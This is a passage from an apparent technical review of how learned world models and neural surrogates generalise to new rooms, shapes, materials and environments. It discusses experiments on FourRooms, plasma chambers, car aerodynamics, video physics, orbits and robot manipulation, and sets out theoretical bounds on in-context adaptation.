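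### The FourRooms experiments

In October 2026, Mesbah and Wu ran essentially the two-room example on a computer, using FourRooms, a grid world whose rooms are 13 cells wide. An agent can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell, and it stays where it is if the next cell is blocked. They trained two kinds of world model in one room for 100,000 steps: Dyna-Q's, which predicts the next observation directly, and TD-MPC's, which predicts the next latent state. They then tested both models in the other three rooms without adjustment.

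They gave the models three types of observation. The first contained the agent's global position and direction. The second replaced the position with the distances to the nearest obstacle or wall in front, behind, left and right. The third combined the two. The measure was the log error ratio

G = log₁₀(E / E_train),

where E is the error in the tested state and E_train is the same model's average error in the training room. A G of 0 means that the error is unchanged, and a G of 1 means that it is ten times as large. The ratio puts each model on its own scale, which is necessary because TD-MPC's errors are measured between latent states and Dyna-Q's between observations. Like the error ratios in the driving tests, it hides how large the errors were to begin with.

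Both models' errors rose in the unseen rooms when the inputs were positions, especially where the coordinates lay farther outside the training range. The errors stayed much closer to their training level when the inputs were distances. Mesbah and Wu present the ratios as heatmaps without averages, so it is clearer which input worked better than how much better it worked.

Models given both distances and coordinates did better than those given only coordinates but worse than those given only distances, which is perhaps the most useful result for practice. The coordinates presumably gave them a second way to fit the training room that failed elsewhere.

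The four rooms differ in both layout and location, so the researchers also varied each separately. In the translation-only tests, they shifted an exact copy of the training room by 26 or 39 cells (two or three room widths). Models with position inputs did worse as the shift grew, while those with distance inputs were much more stable.

In the layout-only test, the room stayed in the same place but its obstacles were rearranged. Models with position inputs made errors around the changed obstacles because a "forward" command that used to move the agent from a given position could now leave it stuck. For these models, the new layout is a dynamics shift, even though the rules of motion are unchanged. They could not learn where the new obstacles are from any amount of training in the old room. A distance sensor would show when the cell ahead is blocked.

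TD-MPC's encoder could have learned to discard the irrelevant coordinates. To check, Mesbah and Wu trained probes, linear formulas that estimate the agent's direction and its position within the room from the latent state. Probes fitted in the training room did not always work in the other rooms, and they failed most when the room was only translated and the model received positions as input. This makes sense because, with only one room in the training data, discarding the coordinates would not have improved the model's predictions.

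### What distances leave out

Mesbah and Wu acknowledge that they chose the distance inputs knowing that the rooms would move, and they call the distance results an "optimistic reference". They regard the combined inputs as closer to real observations, which mix stable features with features that change.

Distance readings can also omit information that a task needs. In FourRooms, the agent's reward at each step depends on its straight-line distance from a goal on the global grid. Two identical rooms produce identical distance readings even if only one contains the goal, so no model could predict both rewards from those readings alone. Similarly, if one of two identical loading bays has a slippery floor, the map coordinate stands in for friction, and removing it would make the predictions worse.

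Four distances also leave out much of a room's shape. If there is an alcove to the left of the next cell, the left-hand distance will jump when the agent moves forward, and the model cannot predict this from the current readings. A model that uses coordinates could at least have memorised the alcove in its training room.

Another option is to build the invariance into the network instead of choosing the inputs by hand. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) tested this on simulated shallow water. A network with a physical constraint and built-in symmetry under shifts, quarter turns and reflections did best in all three tests on starting shapes missing from its training data, such as two overlapping rectangular humps of water. These tests changed the water's initial surface but not the shape of the basin, so they are only indirect evidence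 that the method transfers to new geometry. The built-in symmetry must also hold in the target environment. Reflection symmetry, for example, suits water in a basin but not traffic that keeps to one side of the road.

### A plasma chamber with a movable electrode

Some plasma chambers have an adjustable gap between two electrodes. Changing the gap is a purely geometric change, but unlike changing the location of a room, it affects the plasma. In *AI4Plasma II* (November 2026), Yang, Zou and colleagues trained surrogates for such a chamber, which are learned models used in place of a simulation that took 5.3 hours of processor time on average. Like virtual metrology models, these surrogates are narrower than a world model, since they predict only the time-averaged plasma for given settings, but they also have to represent a shape that varies.

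The training simulations covered gaps from 2 to 6 cm, argon pressures from 0.1 to 1 torr, voltages from 100 to 300 V, and driving frequencies from 13.56 to 67.8 MHz. The researchers compared six models, each trained on 1,000 simulations.

| Model and how it represents the chamber | Error, whole plasma | Error, ion density near the wafer | Error, whole plasma, without the gap as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
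| Geo-FNO-A: stretched onto a reference chamber | 0.90% | 3.94% | 7.31% |
| Geo-FNO-L: learned stretching | 1.01% | 7.15% | 1.01% |
| eDAFNO: distance field on a fixed grid | 1.32% | 13.80% | 1.31% |
| C-MLP: coordinates, one point at a time | 1.64% | 15.29% | 23.35% |
| PCNO: mesh points | 0.90% | 8.00% | 0.92% |
| Transolver: mesh points | 0.85% | 2.76% | 0.85% |

All 100 test simulations came from the same ranges as the training data, so the reported errors apply only to interpolation. Yang and colleagues do not report errors for simulations outside those ranges, so their results don't support using the models at a gap of 1.5 or 7 cm.

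The representation in the last column, Geo-FNO-A, removes too much information. It stretches or squeezes every chamber to fit a reference gap of 2.54 cm. For example, it maps a point 1 cm above the lower electrode in a 4 cm gap to a point a quarter of the way up the reference gap. This lines up corresponding parts of different chambers, which helps the model learn from few examples, but it also erases the size of the gap. Unless the gap is a separate input, the model receives the same input for chambers with different gaps but the same settings, although their plasmas differ. The thin sheaths beside the electrodes, for instance, take up a smaller share of a wide gap than of a narrow one.

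C-MLP fails for a related reason. It processes each point separately, and a point's coordinates alone do not show where the electrodes are. The other four models process the whole mesh or distance field, so they can recover the gap from it.

Models that use the mesh also depend on its density, which is a choice made by the simulation's designers rather than a property of the chamber. When the researchers retrained the models with about a quarter of the mesh points, Transolver's error over the whole plasma rose from 0.85% to 3.34% and PCNO's from 0.90% to 10.05%, while C-MLP's did not change.

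The near-wafer errors are another case of objective mismatch. All six models have an average error below 2% over the whole plasma, but the etching happens at the wafer, where some have errors of 14% or 15%. The researchers gave more weight during training to regions where positive and negative charges separate, such as the sheaths. With only 100 training simulations, this weighting lowered Geo-FNO-A's near-wafer error from 6.1% to 4.2% and left its average error almost unchanged.

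### Familiar families and new kinds of shape

When a paper reports good results on "unseen shapes", the shapes may be slightly stretched versions of the training ones or altogether different. A simple check is to compare the model's error with the error from copying the answer for the most similar training shape. *Learning Interface Breakup* (2026) did this for a model of spray formation. Copying gave about twice the model's squared error, so the model had learned to do more than retrieve the nearest training answer. But every test shape was close to a training shape, so the model was still interpolating. In structural mechanics, *Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation* (2026) reports an R² of at least 0.97 for the stress in plates with new holes. It describes these plates as "geometrically similar" to the training ones.

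*CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of novelty with simulated air pressure on cars. Error is measured relative to the size of the pressures, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting zero everywhere scores 1. On new cars of familiar body types, Transolver's error was 0.150. The researchers then left whole body types out of the training data: estates, notchbacks (with a separate boot) and fastbacks (with a roof that slopes to the tail).

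| Trained on | Training cars | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estates and fastbacks | 5,374 | Notchbacks | 0.173 |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | 5,388 | Estates | 0.239 |
| Fastbacks | 4,265 | Estates and notchbacks | 0.254 |
| Estates | 1,108 | Fastbacks and notchbacks | 0.398 |
| Notchbacks | 1,122 | Estates and fastbacks | 0.430 |
| Estates and notchbacks | 2,231 | Fastbacks | 0.489 |

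The airflow conditions and simulation method were the same throughout, so only the shape changed. A new body type raised the error by at least 15% and sometimes more than tripled it. Fastbacks may be the most unusual shape, but they also make up about two-thirds of the dataset, so excluding them leaves much less training data. Elrefaie and colleagues point out that separating the two explanations would require training sets of equal size.

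In *ChannelFlow-Tools*, Kavane, Schröder and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with simpler objects. They simulated flow past spheres, cuboids, cylinders, cones, wedges and tori (ring shapes), then trained three types of network on five of these families and tested them on the sixth, holding out each family in turn. In all 18 combinations of network and held-out family, the error in the wake behind the object was higher than for familiar families. The worst result came from a Fourier neural operator tested on the torus, the only shape with a hole through it. Each network received a full distance field, so a complete description of the new shape was not enough to match the accuracy on familiar ones.

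Transfer to a new shape can work when the same rule applies to every part of a surface. For example, the electric potential at a point near a charged surface is the sum of contributions from every small patch, and each contribution depends only on the patch's charge and its distance from the point. A network that has learned this rule can add up the contributions over a surface it was never trained on. *Geometric Generalization of Neural Operators from a Kernel Integral Perspective* (2026) develops this explanation for fixed linear laws and reports robust results on diverse shapes. It also reports success with airflow around vehicles, but the explanation does not strictly apply there because airflow is nonlinear.

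### When the simulation changes along with the shape

Surrogates transfer less well to a different dataset than to a body type left out of training. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested five surrogates trained on one set of 436 notchbacks on four other vehicle datasets, without adjustment. Transolver's pressure error rose from 0.042 on its own dataset to between 0.73 and 1.04 on the others. In nine of the 20 combinations of surrogate and dataset, the error was above 1, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

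The shapes alone don't explain this, because the datasets also differ in scale, air speed, simulation software and the way they approximate turbulence. Nerrise and colleagues separate the two causes in a bound:

|R_T − R_S| ≤ L·D + δ

R_T and R_S are the model's average errors in the target and source. D measures how far apart the two collections of shapes are, L limits how fast the target error can change with shape, and δ is the largest difference between source and target error for the same shape. Better coverage of shapes reduces D but not δ.

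Their results suggest that δ matters a good deal. Transolver's error was higher on the ordinary cars in DrivAerNet++ (1.02) than on the simplified blocks in WindsorML (0.79), even though the ordinary cars are closer in shape to the training cars. In CarBench, which also uses DrivAerNet++, a Transolver trained only on notchbacks from the same simulations as the test cars had an error of 0.43 on the other two body types. The change of simulation may not account for the whole gap between 1.02 and 0.43, because the CarBench model also had more than twice as many training cars.

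Fine-tuning Transolver on ten simulations from DrivAerNet++ reduced its error from 1.02 to 0.20. Most of that gain came from the new data, since the same network trained from scratch on those ten simulations reached 0.22. Across all surrogates and datasets, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons of pressure and surface friction.

Training first on many more shapes may work better. *SimpFlow* (Li and Xiao, 2026) first trained a model on about 9,000 shapes with a simplified flow that leaves out viscosity, which takes about a tenth of a second per example to compute. The model then needed 35% to 68% fewer full simulations to match one trained from scratch.

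If the governing equations are known, a solver can also correct the learned prediction. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for 3,405 wing sections in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*. Nearly all of these sections were farther from the nearest training shape than 99% of the training shapes were from their own nearest neighbor in the training set. The solver starts from the learned prediction, measures how much it violates the equations of flow, and adjusts it until the violation almost disappears.

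In the worst 5% of cases, the learned model alone misjudged the lift coefficient by at least 0.056. After the solver corrected the predictions, that figure fell to 0.000036. The solver met its target within 12 seconds in 97% of cases and was typically 5.8 times faster than when it started from a uniform flow. The learned predictions grew steadily worse as the researchers gradually deformed a wing section into a thick ellipse, but they remained good enough as starting points. The method works because the same known equations apply to every shape, whereas no comparable equations exist for how drivers in a new city will react to a narrower lane.

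## New materials and contact: whether a model has learned a law or a pattern

A foam block and a wooden block with the same coat of paint look alike to a camera until a gripper squeezes them. Under a force of 10 newtons, a block with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre compresses by 10 mm, while one with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per millimetre compresses by 0.01 mm. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of embodied world models that a person reaching for a cup anticipates its weight and resistance and shapes the hand in advance. A world model also has to predict these properties from appearance and past data, and it can get them wrong when the material is unfamiliar.

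Even contact can fail to reveal how much friction a surface has, as it did when the car braked gently. A push of 5 newtons won't move a 2 kg box on a floor with a friction coefficient of either 0.4 or 0.5, so it can't show which floor the box is on. A push of 9 newtons can, because it moves the box only on the floor with the lower coefficient.

Plasticity, a material's tendency to keep a new shape after a large enough load, is even harder to detect. Two steel strips that begin to deform permanently at stresses of 250 and 350 megapascals have practically the same stiffness, so they bend and spring back in the same way at stresses below 250. At 300 megapascals, the first strip stays bent and the second springs back. Permanent bending also hardens most metals, so a strip's response depends on its past loads.

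Contact also changes an object's velocity abruptly. If a ball hits the floor at 3 m/s and rebounds at 2.4 m/s, its velocity changes by 5.4 m/s almost at once. A model that predicts the bounce 10 milliseconds late has the velocity wrong by 5.4 m/s during that time, although its position error never exceeds about 5 cm. When the timing is uncertain, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict an average of the falling and rising velocities, which is wrong both before and after the bounce.

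### The argument from failed transfer

Failures with new materials, cities and machines suggest a general conclusion about what these models learn:

1. Physical laws hold everywhere.
2. A model that had learned them would therefore predict well in a new environment.
3. World models often predict badly in new environments.
4. So they have learned patterns in their training data instead of laws.

The driving, factory and aerodynamics experiments provide plenty of support for the third premise. The first premise is true of fundamental physics, but the rules that engineers use for materials are mostly approximations with a limited range. For example, a spring's force is proportional to its stretch only until the spring yields, so a model could learn that rule perfectly and still fail on an overloaded spring.

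The second premise is the weak one. The formula for braking distance is a good law, but with the dry road's friction it gives only half the distance the car needs on the slippery road. A law needs parameter values and a starting state to make any prediction. The premise should say that a model with the right law, parameter values and starting state would predict well. A bad prediction then shows only that the model lacks at least one of the three.

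The argument is still useful despite this objection, because a failure does count against the law if the experiment leaves the parameters unchanged and supplies enough information to work out the state. Good predictions are also ambiguous, since a flexible curve can closely fit the data in the training range without following any general rule.

### Balls moving in a straight line

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) came close to meeting those conditions. They trained video models on simulated balls that rolled steadily, collided or fell. Gravity and density never changed, and the first three frames showed each ball's size and speed, so nothing important was hidden.

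For steady motion at speeds within the training range, the largest model in the main comparison had a velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring positions in the videos. Outside the range, its error was 0.427. Increasing the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos improved predictions within the range but did not consistently improve those outside it.

In one test, researchers trained a model on fast balls, including mirrored videos in which the balls rolled the other way, and then showed it slow ones. Some of the slow balls reversed direction. This makes sense if the model was imitating the most similar training video, whereas no wrong value of a hidden parameter would make a freely rolling ball reverse. In another test, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square, as if it were matching the ball to training examples by colour.

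When the researchers also supplied the initial state as numbers for the collision videos, the errors outside the training range became slightly larger. This suggests that the models had not simply misjudged the state, so the evidence in this case favours the explanation that they learned a pattern rather than a law.

The models did handle unfamiliar collisions when the training data covered cases on either side of them, even if a large range in between was missing. They also learned to combine familiar objects in new ways. When the models were trained on 6 combinations of objects, people judged 67% of their videos of new combinations physically implausible. With 60 combinations, the figure was 10%. Some of the remaining errors came from contact, because a difference of one pixel can determine whether a ball fits through a gap. However, these models were fairly small and trained from scratch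 on simple shapes, and much larger ones now exist.

### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is another test, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

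The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force on each planet, which should be proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and sun and r is the distance between them. They searched for the formula that best described the model's outputs. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include the distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

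Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It trains a model on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, then checks whether the model gives similar answers for similar states. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Experiments with models of the board game Othello showed why a model can have this flaw and still predict well. When the researchers fine-tuned these models to reconstruct the board, many of the reconstructions were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board, because the models had retained enough to predict the next move but not the whole board.

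The force test is a little unfair because a planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's mass, so the recordings contain almost no information about one of the two masses in the formula. But this can't explain the whole failure, because a model that assumed an average mass for every planet could still have predicted a force that falls with the square of the distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the model had to learn which ones were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it was unlikely to represent gravity.

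Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, on a simpler dataset with one planet per star, and added noise to the past positions during training. They varied how many past positions the model received. The table shows how well a linear formula recovered two kinds of quantity from the model's internal activity.

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
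| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same type of network represented Newton's force when given two past positions and Kepler's ellipse when given a hundred. The version with the longer history also predicted better, so anyone choosing between the two by their error on familiar orbits would have picked the one that represented the ellipse.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the force version would generalise better to very unfamiliar situations, but their orbits all had the same central mass. Around a star twice as heavy, a planet at the same distance accelerates twice as much. The force model receives only two positions, which give the planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so it could not distinguish the heavier star and would apply the right law with the wrong constant. A third position would let it work out the acceleration, and from that the star's mass, but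 restricting the model to two positions helped it learn the force.

### Lamps in an earthquake

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that video models can learn laws. The researchers adapted six large models, already trained on ordinary video, to simulated lamps hanging from a shaking ceiling. The training penalised errors in the video and contained no equation of motion. The researchers count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network.

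Their hardest test used a small effect. If a pendulum's period for tiny swings is T₀, a swing released from an angle θ₀ (in radians) has a period of about

T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16).

A pendulum takes 7.1% longer to complete a swing from 60° than from 10°. This and related effects made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in training, and 1% of the training clips included swings beyond 45°. A model that imitated typical clips would give every swing the same period.

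After receiving two seconds of a real swing, five of the six models reproduced the longer period. Most of the effect remained when the researchers substituted an artificial swing whose period did not depend on the angle, so the models were not just copying the period from those two seconds.

The results differed when the models started from a single image of a lamp at 60°. Only Wan reproduced the effect, and only in three of four repetitions. Hunyuan left the lamp hanging motionless in mid-air, but it passed the same test when given two seconds of motion. It had learned the law but failed to infer the lamp's state from one image. The argument that failed transfer shows a model has not learned the law overlooks this possibility.

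The study also tested how a wrong parameter affects a correct law. The researchers supplied each lamp's effective length as a number, then deliberately supplied wrong values. The exact equation of motion had an error of 11.5 mm with the right length and 175 to 214 mm with a wrong one. With a wrong length, it did far worse than Wan, the learned model, which had an error of 38 to 39 mm because it relied little on the supplied number and inferred the length from the image.

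Wan's inferred lengths remained fairly accurate for lamps shorter and longer than any in training. For two smaller models trained from scratch, low error on familiar lamps did not predict how well they would transfer. They had about half of Wan's error on lamps much like the training ones, but they lost the lamp's shape when it started from a steep angle, and they merged three lamps into one.

Length is an easy parameter because it is visible. Damping, which determines how quickly a swing dies away, was the same in all the lamp videos, so the results do not show whether a model could predict the motion of a lamp with a rusty pivot. Wan also modeled contact poorly. The researchers trained it on videos of a block that rocks on the floor and loses speed each time it lands. In Wan's own videos, the block lost only 31% as much speed as it should have, and still less than half as much when the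 model was given the true recent motion. Li and colleagues suggest that brief events provide too little training signal.

### When the data cannot determine the law

Sometimes the recordings fit several laws, so even a perfect learner could not tell which one is right. For example, suppose a lid snaps either open or shut, and its position x, which runs from −1 (shut) to 1 (open), changes at the rate x − x³. The lid moves to 1 from any position above 0 and to −1 from any position below 0.

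If every recording starts above 0, the rule x − |x|³ fits them just as well. Below 0, this rule sends x towards minus infinity instead of to −1. More recordings that start above 0 cannot help to choose between the two rules. The steel strips pose the same problem, because tests below 250 megapascals don't show the stress at which either strip will yield.

A basin of attraction is a set of starting positions that all lead to the same long-run behaviour. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) identifies separate basins as a source of distribution shift. In a system with one basin, predicting from a new starting point is essentially ordinary generalization, and even short recordings of a chaotic system can be enough. With several basins, the training data must contain information about all of them. Most benchmarks in the field have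 used systems with a single basin, which probably makes learned models look more general than they are.

### The arm and the object

Real robots face all these difficulties at once. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether world models predict what happens when a robot handles fruit, towels, water and drawers. A model receives the first camera image and the recorded commands and generates a video, which the benchmark compares with the real recording. The test set has 335 episodes, some with human hands instead of robots. The main recordings last about two minutes each, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them fail.

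The failures matter because robot training data usually show success. In one example, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the model's video shows the gripper holding it. A model would make this mistake if it had learned that fruit moves with a gripper that closes near it, or if it had learned how grasping works but got the gripper's position wrong by a few millimetres.

The benchmark scores from 0 to 100 how closely the arm and the object follow their real paths. In the first 30 seconds of the recordings from one robot, the model IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. All seven models scored higher for the arm than for the object in every setting where the researchers tested them.

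The gap is unsurprising because the arm is easier to predict than the object. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, so a model that has learned only the robot's geometry can draw it correctly. The object's path depends on contact, weight and friction, which the commands do not contain. A model could therefore match the whole image well mostly by drawing the arm correctly. Part of the gap may also come from measurement, since small objects are probably harder to track than a large arm.

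Models that followed the motion closely did not necessarily predict the outcome either. GE-Sim 2.0, the strongest model on that robot, scored 73.5 for following the paths of the arm and object over full episodes, but 60.3 for matching the real outcome of each attempt. About 60% of the real attempts succeeded, so a model that always shows success would be a useful baseline.

Most models did fairly well at pouring water and worse at picking fruit. Duan and colleagues suggest that a large cup is easier to grasp than a small piece of fruit, so the precision of the contact may have mattered more in these tests than the complexity of the material.

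Researchers would need to start real robots from the same state and change one action or one material at a time to tell whether a model has learned a law or a pattern. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, found that almost none of them measure counterfactual predictions, or what would have happened under a different action.

### What success in many environments implies

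In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its reward. The model is exact if the decisions are optimal. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and how strongly, so it can predict the effect of changing one of them.

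A simple case shows the idea behind the proof. A robot must choose a firm grip for slippery objects and a gentle grip for all others, with the same reward for either correct choice. It cannot tell in advance which objects are slippery, but a share p of them normally are. Someone now replaces a share q of the objects with slippery ones and informs the robot of the change. The firm grip becomes the better choice when

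q + (1 − q)p = ½.

If the robot switches to the firm grip at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. An observer can therefore work out from the robot's choices alone what it has learned about the objects. With enough different changes, the observer can use the same method to work out how the variables affect one another.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent has to know which change has occurred, and the changes must affect all the relevant variables. The best decision must also depend on the environment, because an agent that can always do the same thing needs no model. The decision must affect the reward directly, not through another variable. This last assumption excludes many ordinary robot tasks, such as pushing a box and earning a reward for where it stops.

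The theorem does not support the original argument from failed transfer either. It shows that near-optimal behaviour under all these changes requires a causal model, but an agent with a correct causal model can still fail because it has no information that the floor is now slippery. It does not show that training on more data will produce such an agent, or that the agent's causal model will exist as a readable component inside the network. Doing well in three or four cities also covers far less than the range of changes the proof requires.

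### Representing what objects do

Storing general rules separately from facts about particular objects can make transfer easier. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoleWorld*, tried this in a survival game that language models play through text. Their system describes an object by its role, such as "provides a resource", and by values such as the resource it provides and the tool the player needs. The rules refer only to roles, so they still apply if a tree starts to provide iron instead of wood.

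The researchers built the roles and rules in the standard game, then moved the system to seven altered versions in which, for example, cows could attack or stone could contain diamonds. When a prediction failed, the system first tried to correct the values. It reconsidered the object's role only if no change of value could explain what had happened. In practice, this separates a wrong parameter from a wrong law, although the rules themselves stayed fixed and the system could revise only which rule applied to an object.

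RoleWorld earned an average reward of 6.5 when a small language model chose the actions, compared with 2.5 for the next-best method. The gap was smaller with a stronger language model (8.1 against 6.8), although the runner-up had first practised for five episodes in each altered game.

Updating helped most where the task requirements had changed. In that version of the game, the system earned a reward of 0.9 with everything frozen, 1.4 when it could update only the values, and 6.8 when it could also reassign roles. Without instructions to deliberately test uncertain objects, its average reward across the seven versions fell from 6.5 to 3.6, lower than the 4.9 it earned with no updating.

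In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues corrupted what the system had learned about the standard game. When they gave 90% of the objects the wrong roles, the system recovered all the roles within 100 interactions. When they corrupted 90% of the values instead, only about 65% were correct after 300 interactions. A wrong role usually causes an obvious surprise, whereas a wrong value may matter only in particular circumstances. Many of the game's values come from a short list, such as wood, coal or iron, but friction and stiffness vary continuously, and a gentle touch may reveal neither.

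## Estimating a new environment's hidden properties from a little experience

A single hard stop is enough to measure the friction of an unfamiliar road. If a car slows at 3.4 m/s² with its brakes fully applied, dividing that by g gives a friction coefficient of 0.35. Engineers can use such measurements to fit the parameters of a physical simulator or update a network's weights, or they can leave the weights alone and give the network the recorded transitions as an extra input.

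### Fitting a physical simulator

Engineers call the first procedure system identification. They write equations with unknown parameters, run them under the same conditions as the real system, and adjust the parameters until the results match the measurements. For the braking car, the equation is a = μg and the only unknown is μ.

In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated eight unknowns in an etching process from little data. The Bosch process cuts deep trenches in silicon by repeatedly coating the trench with a protective polymer, clearing the polymer from the bottom with ions, and etching the exposed silicon. The simulator, ViennaPS, requires the number of ions and neutral particles that reach the wafer per second in each stage. These fluxes are not settings on the machine, so the researchers inferred them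 from the depth and sidewall angle of finished trenches, which they measured in electron microscope images of cross-sections.

For the first of two recipes, they fitted the fluxes to 12 trenches and tested the result on eight others. In each round, the simulator ran six candidate sets of fluxes. Some were random variations, a language model proposed others based on the current errors, and a fast statistical approximation of the simulator selected the rest. After ten rounds, the fitting error was less than a quarter of the error with random variation alone.

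On the test trenches, calibration cut the average depth error from 25.7 to 0.78 micrometres for the first recipe and from 14.3 to 0.15 for the second. But the uncalibrated simulator was a weak baseline, off by more than 80%. In the first recipe, every test trench had the same number of cycles as some of the fitted ones. Linear interpolation between those fitted trenches predicts the test depths to within roughly 0.5 micrometres on average, better than the calibrated simulator's 0.78. Using the fitted trenches' average sidewall angle as the prediction also gives a slightly smaller error than the simulator, 0.75° against 0.85°. The simulator's physics should help more for cycle counts that nobody has measured, where there is nothing to interpolate between, but the study does not test this.

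In a separate test on the first recipe, the depth error fell from 4.3 micrometres with six fitted trenches to 0.59 with ten and 0.51 with fourteen. Jia and colleagues fitted each recipe separately and did not test the fluxes on another machine. A second chamber would probably need its own fit. No choice of fluxes can correct for an effect that the equations leave out, such as deposits that build up on the chamber walls from one wafer to the next.

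### Updating the weights

The second procedure needs no equations and continues training the network on data from the target environment. SparseDrive's adaptation in Singapore and the fine-tuning on the second milling machine both used this procedure.

In the one-weight braking model, the weight has to fall from 0.69 to 0.34 m/s on the slippery road. If each update removes half of the remaining error, the weight falls to 0.52, 0.43, 0.39 and then 0.36 over four steps of hard braking. The model is then wrong on dry roads until it relearns them. In a large network, a few seconds of data cannot determine millions of weights, and an update that corrects one prediction may make others worse.

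In *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model called TrajWorld on over a million trajectories from 80 simulated environments, then fine-tuned it on 15 datasets from three other environments. On 12 of the 15, it predicted better on average than the same network trained from scratch, and its advantage was larger when there was less target data. A simpler network that padded every environment's readings with zeros to a common length did worse with pretraining than without it.

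### Giving a frozen network recent transitions

In the third procedure the weights stay frozen, and the network receives a context of transitions from the target along with the present state and action. Ideally, it then predicts

p(s′ | s, a, C) = Σ p(s′ | s, a, θ) · p(θ | C),

where C is the context and the last factor is the probability of each value of the hidden parameter given that context. Without context, a model can only weight the values by how often they occurred in the source. A few transitions of hard braking shift nearly all the weight to the right value.

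Networks learn to estimate these properties from recordings grouped by environment. In each training step, the network receives some transitions from one environment as context and predicts a different transition from the same environment. The recordings only need to be labeled by environment, so nobody has to measure properties such as friction. Adapting to a new environment, such as a different road, then takes one pass through the network, and discarding the context undoes the adaptation. However, the network can adapt only in ways that it learned during training.

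### Recognising an environment or learning it

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environment recognition from environment learning, two ways a network can use context. In recognition, the weights store the dynamics of each training environment, and the network uses the context only to identify the closest one. In learning, the network builds its prediction from the transitions in the context, without matching them to a stored environment.

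Suppose a network has stored two roads, with friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.2, and the car is now on a road with a coefficient of 0.35. If the network only recognizes stored roads, it selects 0.2, the closer match, and predicts that the car will stop from 50 km/h in 49 m, when the correct distance is 28 m. More context makes the match more certain but doesn't correct the prediction. If the network instead learns from the context, it estimates the deceleration of 3.4 m/s² and uses it to predict the stopping distance.

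Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error of each method, measured as total variation distance. For recognition it is

error ≤ min[α(|E| − 1)/(3√T), D] + B.

The part in square brackets is the error from choosing the wrong stored environment. It shrinks with the square root of T, the number of transitions in the context, and grows with |E|, the number of training environments. It is at most D, the largest distance between any two training environments. B, the distance between the new environment and the closest stored model, does not depend on T, so more context does not reduce it.

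The factor α measures how unevenly the differences between environments are spread. It is near 1 if two environments differ about equally everywhere, and large if they are almost identical except in a few states and actions. For example, if two roads differ only under hard braking, which makes up 1% of the cases, α is 10. The same guarantee then requires 100 times as much context as with α = 1.

For learning, the limit is

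error ≤ √(2|O||S||A| · log(4|O|/δ)/T),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and log is the natural logarithm. There is no counterpart to B, because the estimate is simply how often each outcome followed a given state and action in the context. With enough repetitions, these frequencies approach the true probabilities in any environment, whether or not it resembles one from training.

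Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes a context of about 400,000 transitions when there are ten states, ten observations and three brake settings. This figure assumes a learner that treats every combination of state and action separately. A trained network can need far fewer transitions if it has learned that a single number, friction, governs all the combinations.

The proofs assume that states, observations and actions come from finite sets, that the model infers the current state perfectly, and that training has gone far enough. They also assume that the context samples every state and action evenly and independently, and that recognition picks the environment under which the context is most probable. The limit for learning also applies only above a minimum context length, about 28,000 transitions in this example. Ordinary driving badly violates even sampling because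 drivers seldom brake hard.

Comparing the two limits suggests that networks will tend towards learning when they train on many simple environments, and towards recognition when they train on a few complicated ones. This is only a reasonable guess, because a lower upper limit does not guarantee a lower error. The problem with recognition also doesn't show up during training, because a network that has memorised its training environments has a B of almost zero in all of them.

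### Cart-poles and mazes

The researchers tested these ideas on simulated cart-poles, in which a moving cart balances a pole. They varied gravity, the two masses and the pole's length, and kept the total amount of training data the same. A network trained on four cart-poles predicted those four well and unfamiliar ones much worse, as expected if it were recognizing familiar systems. A network trained on 8,000 varied cart-poles did best on unfamiliar ones, but it needed more than ten transitions of context to outperform the network trained on four.

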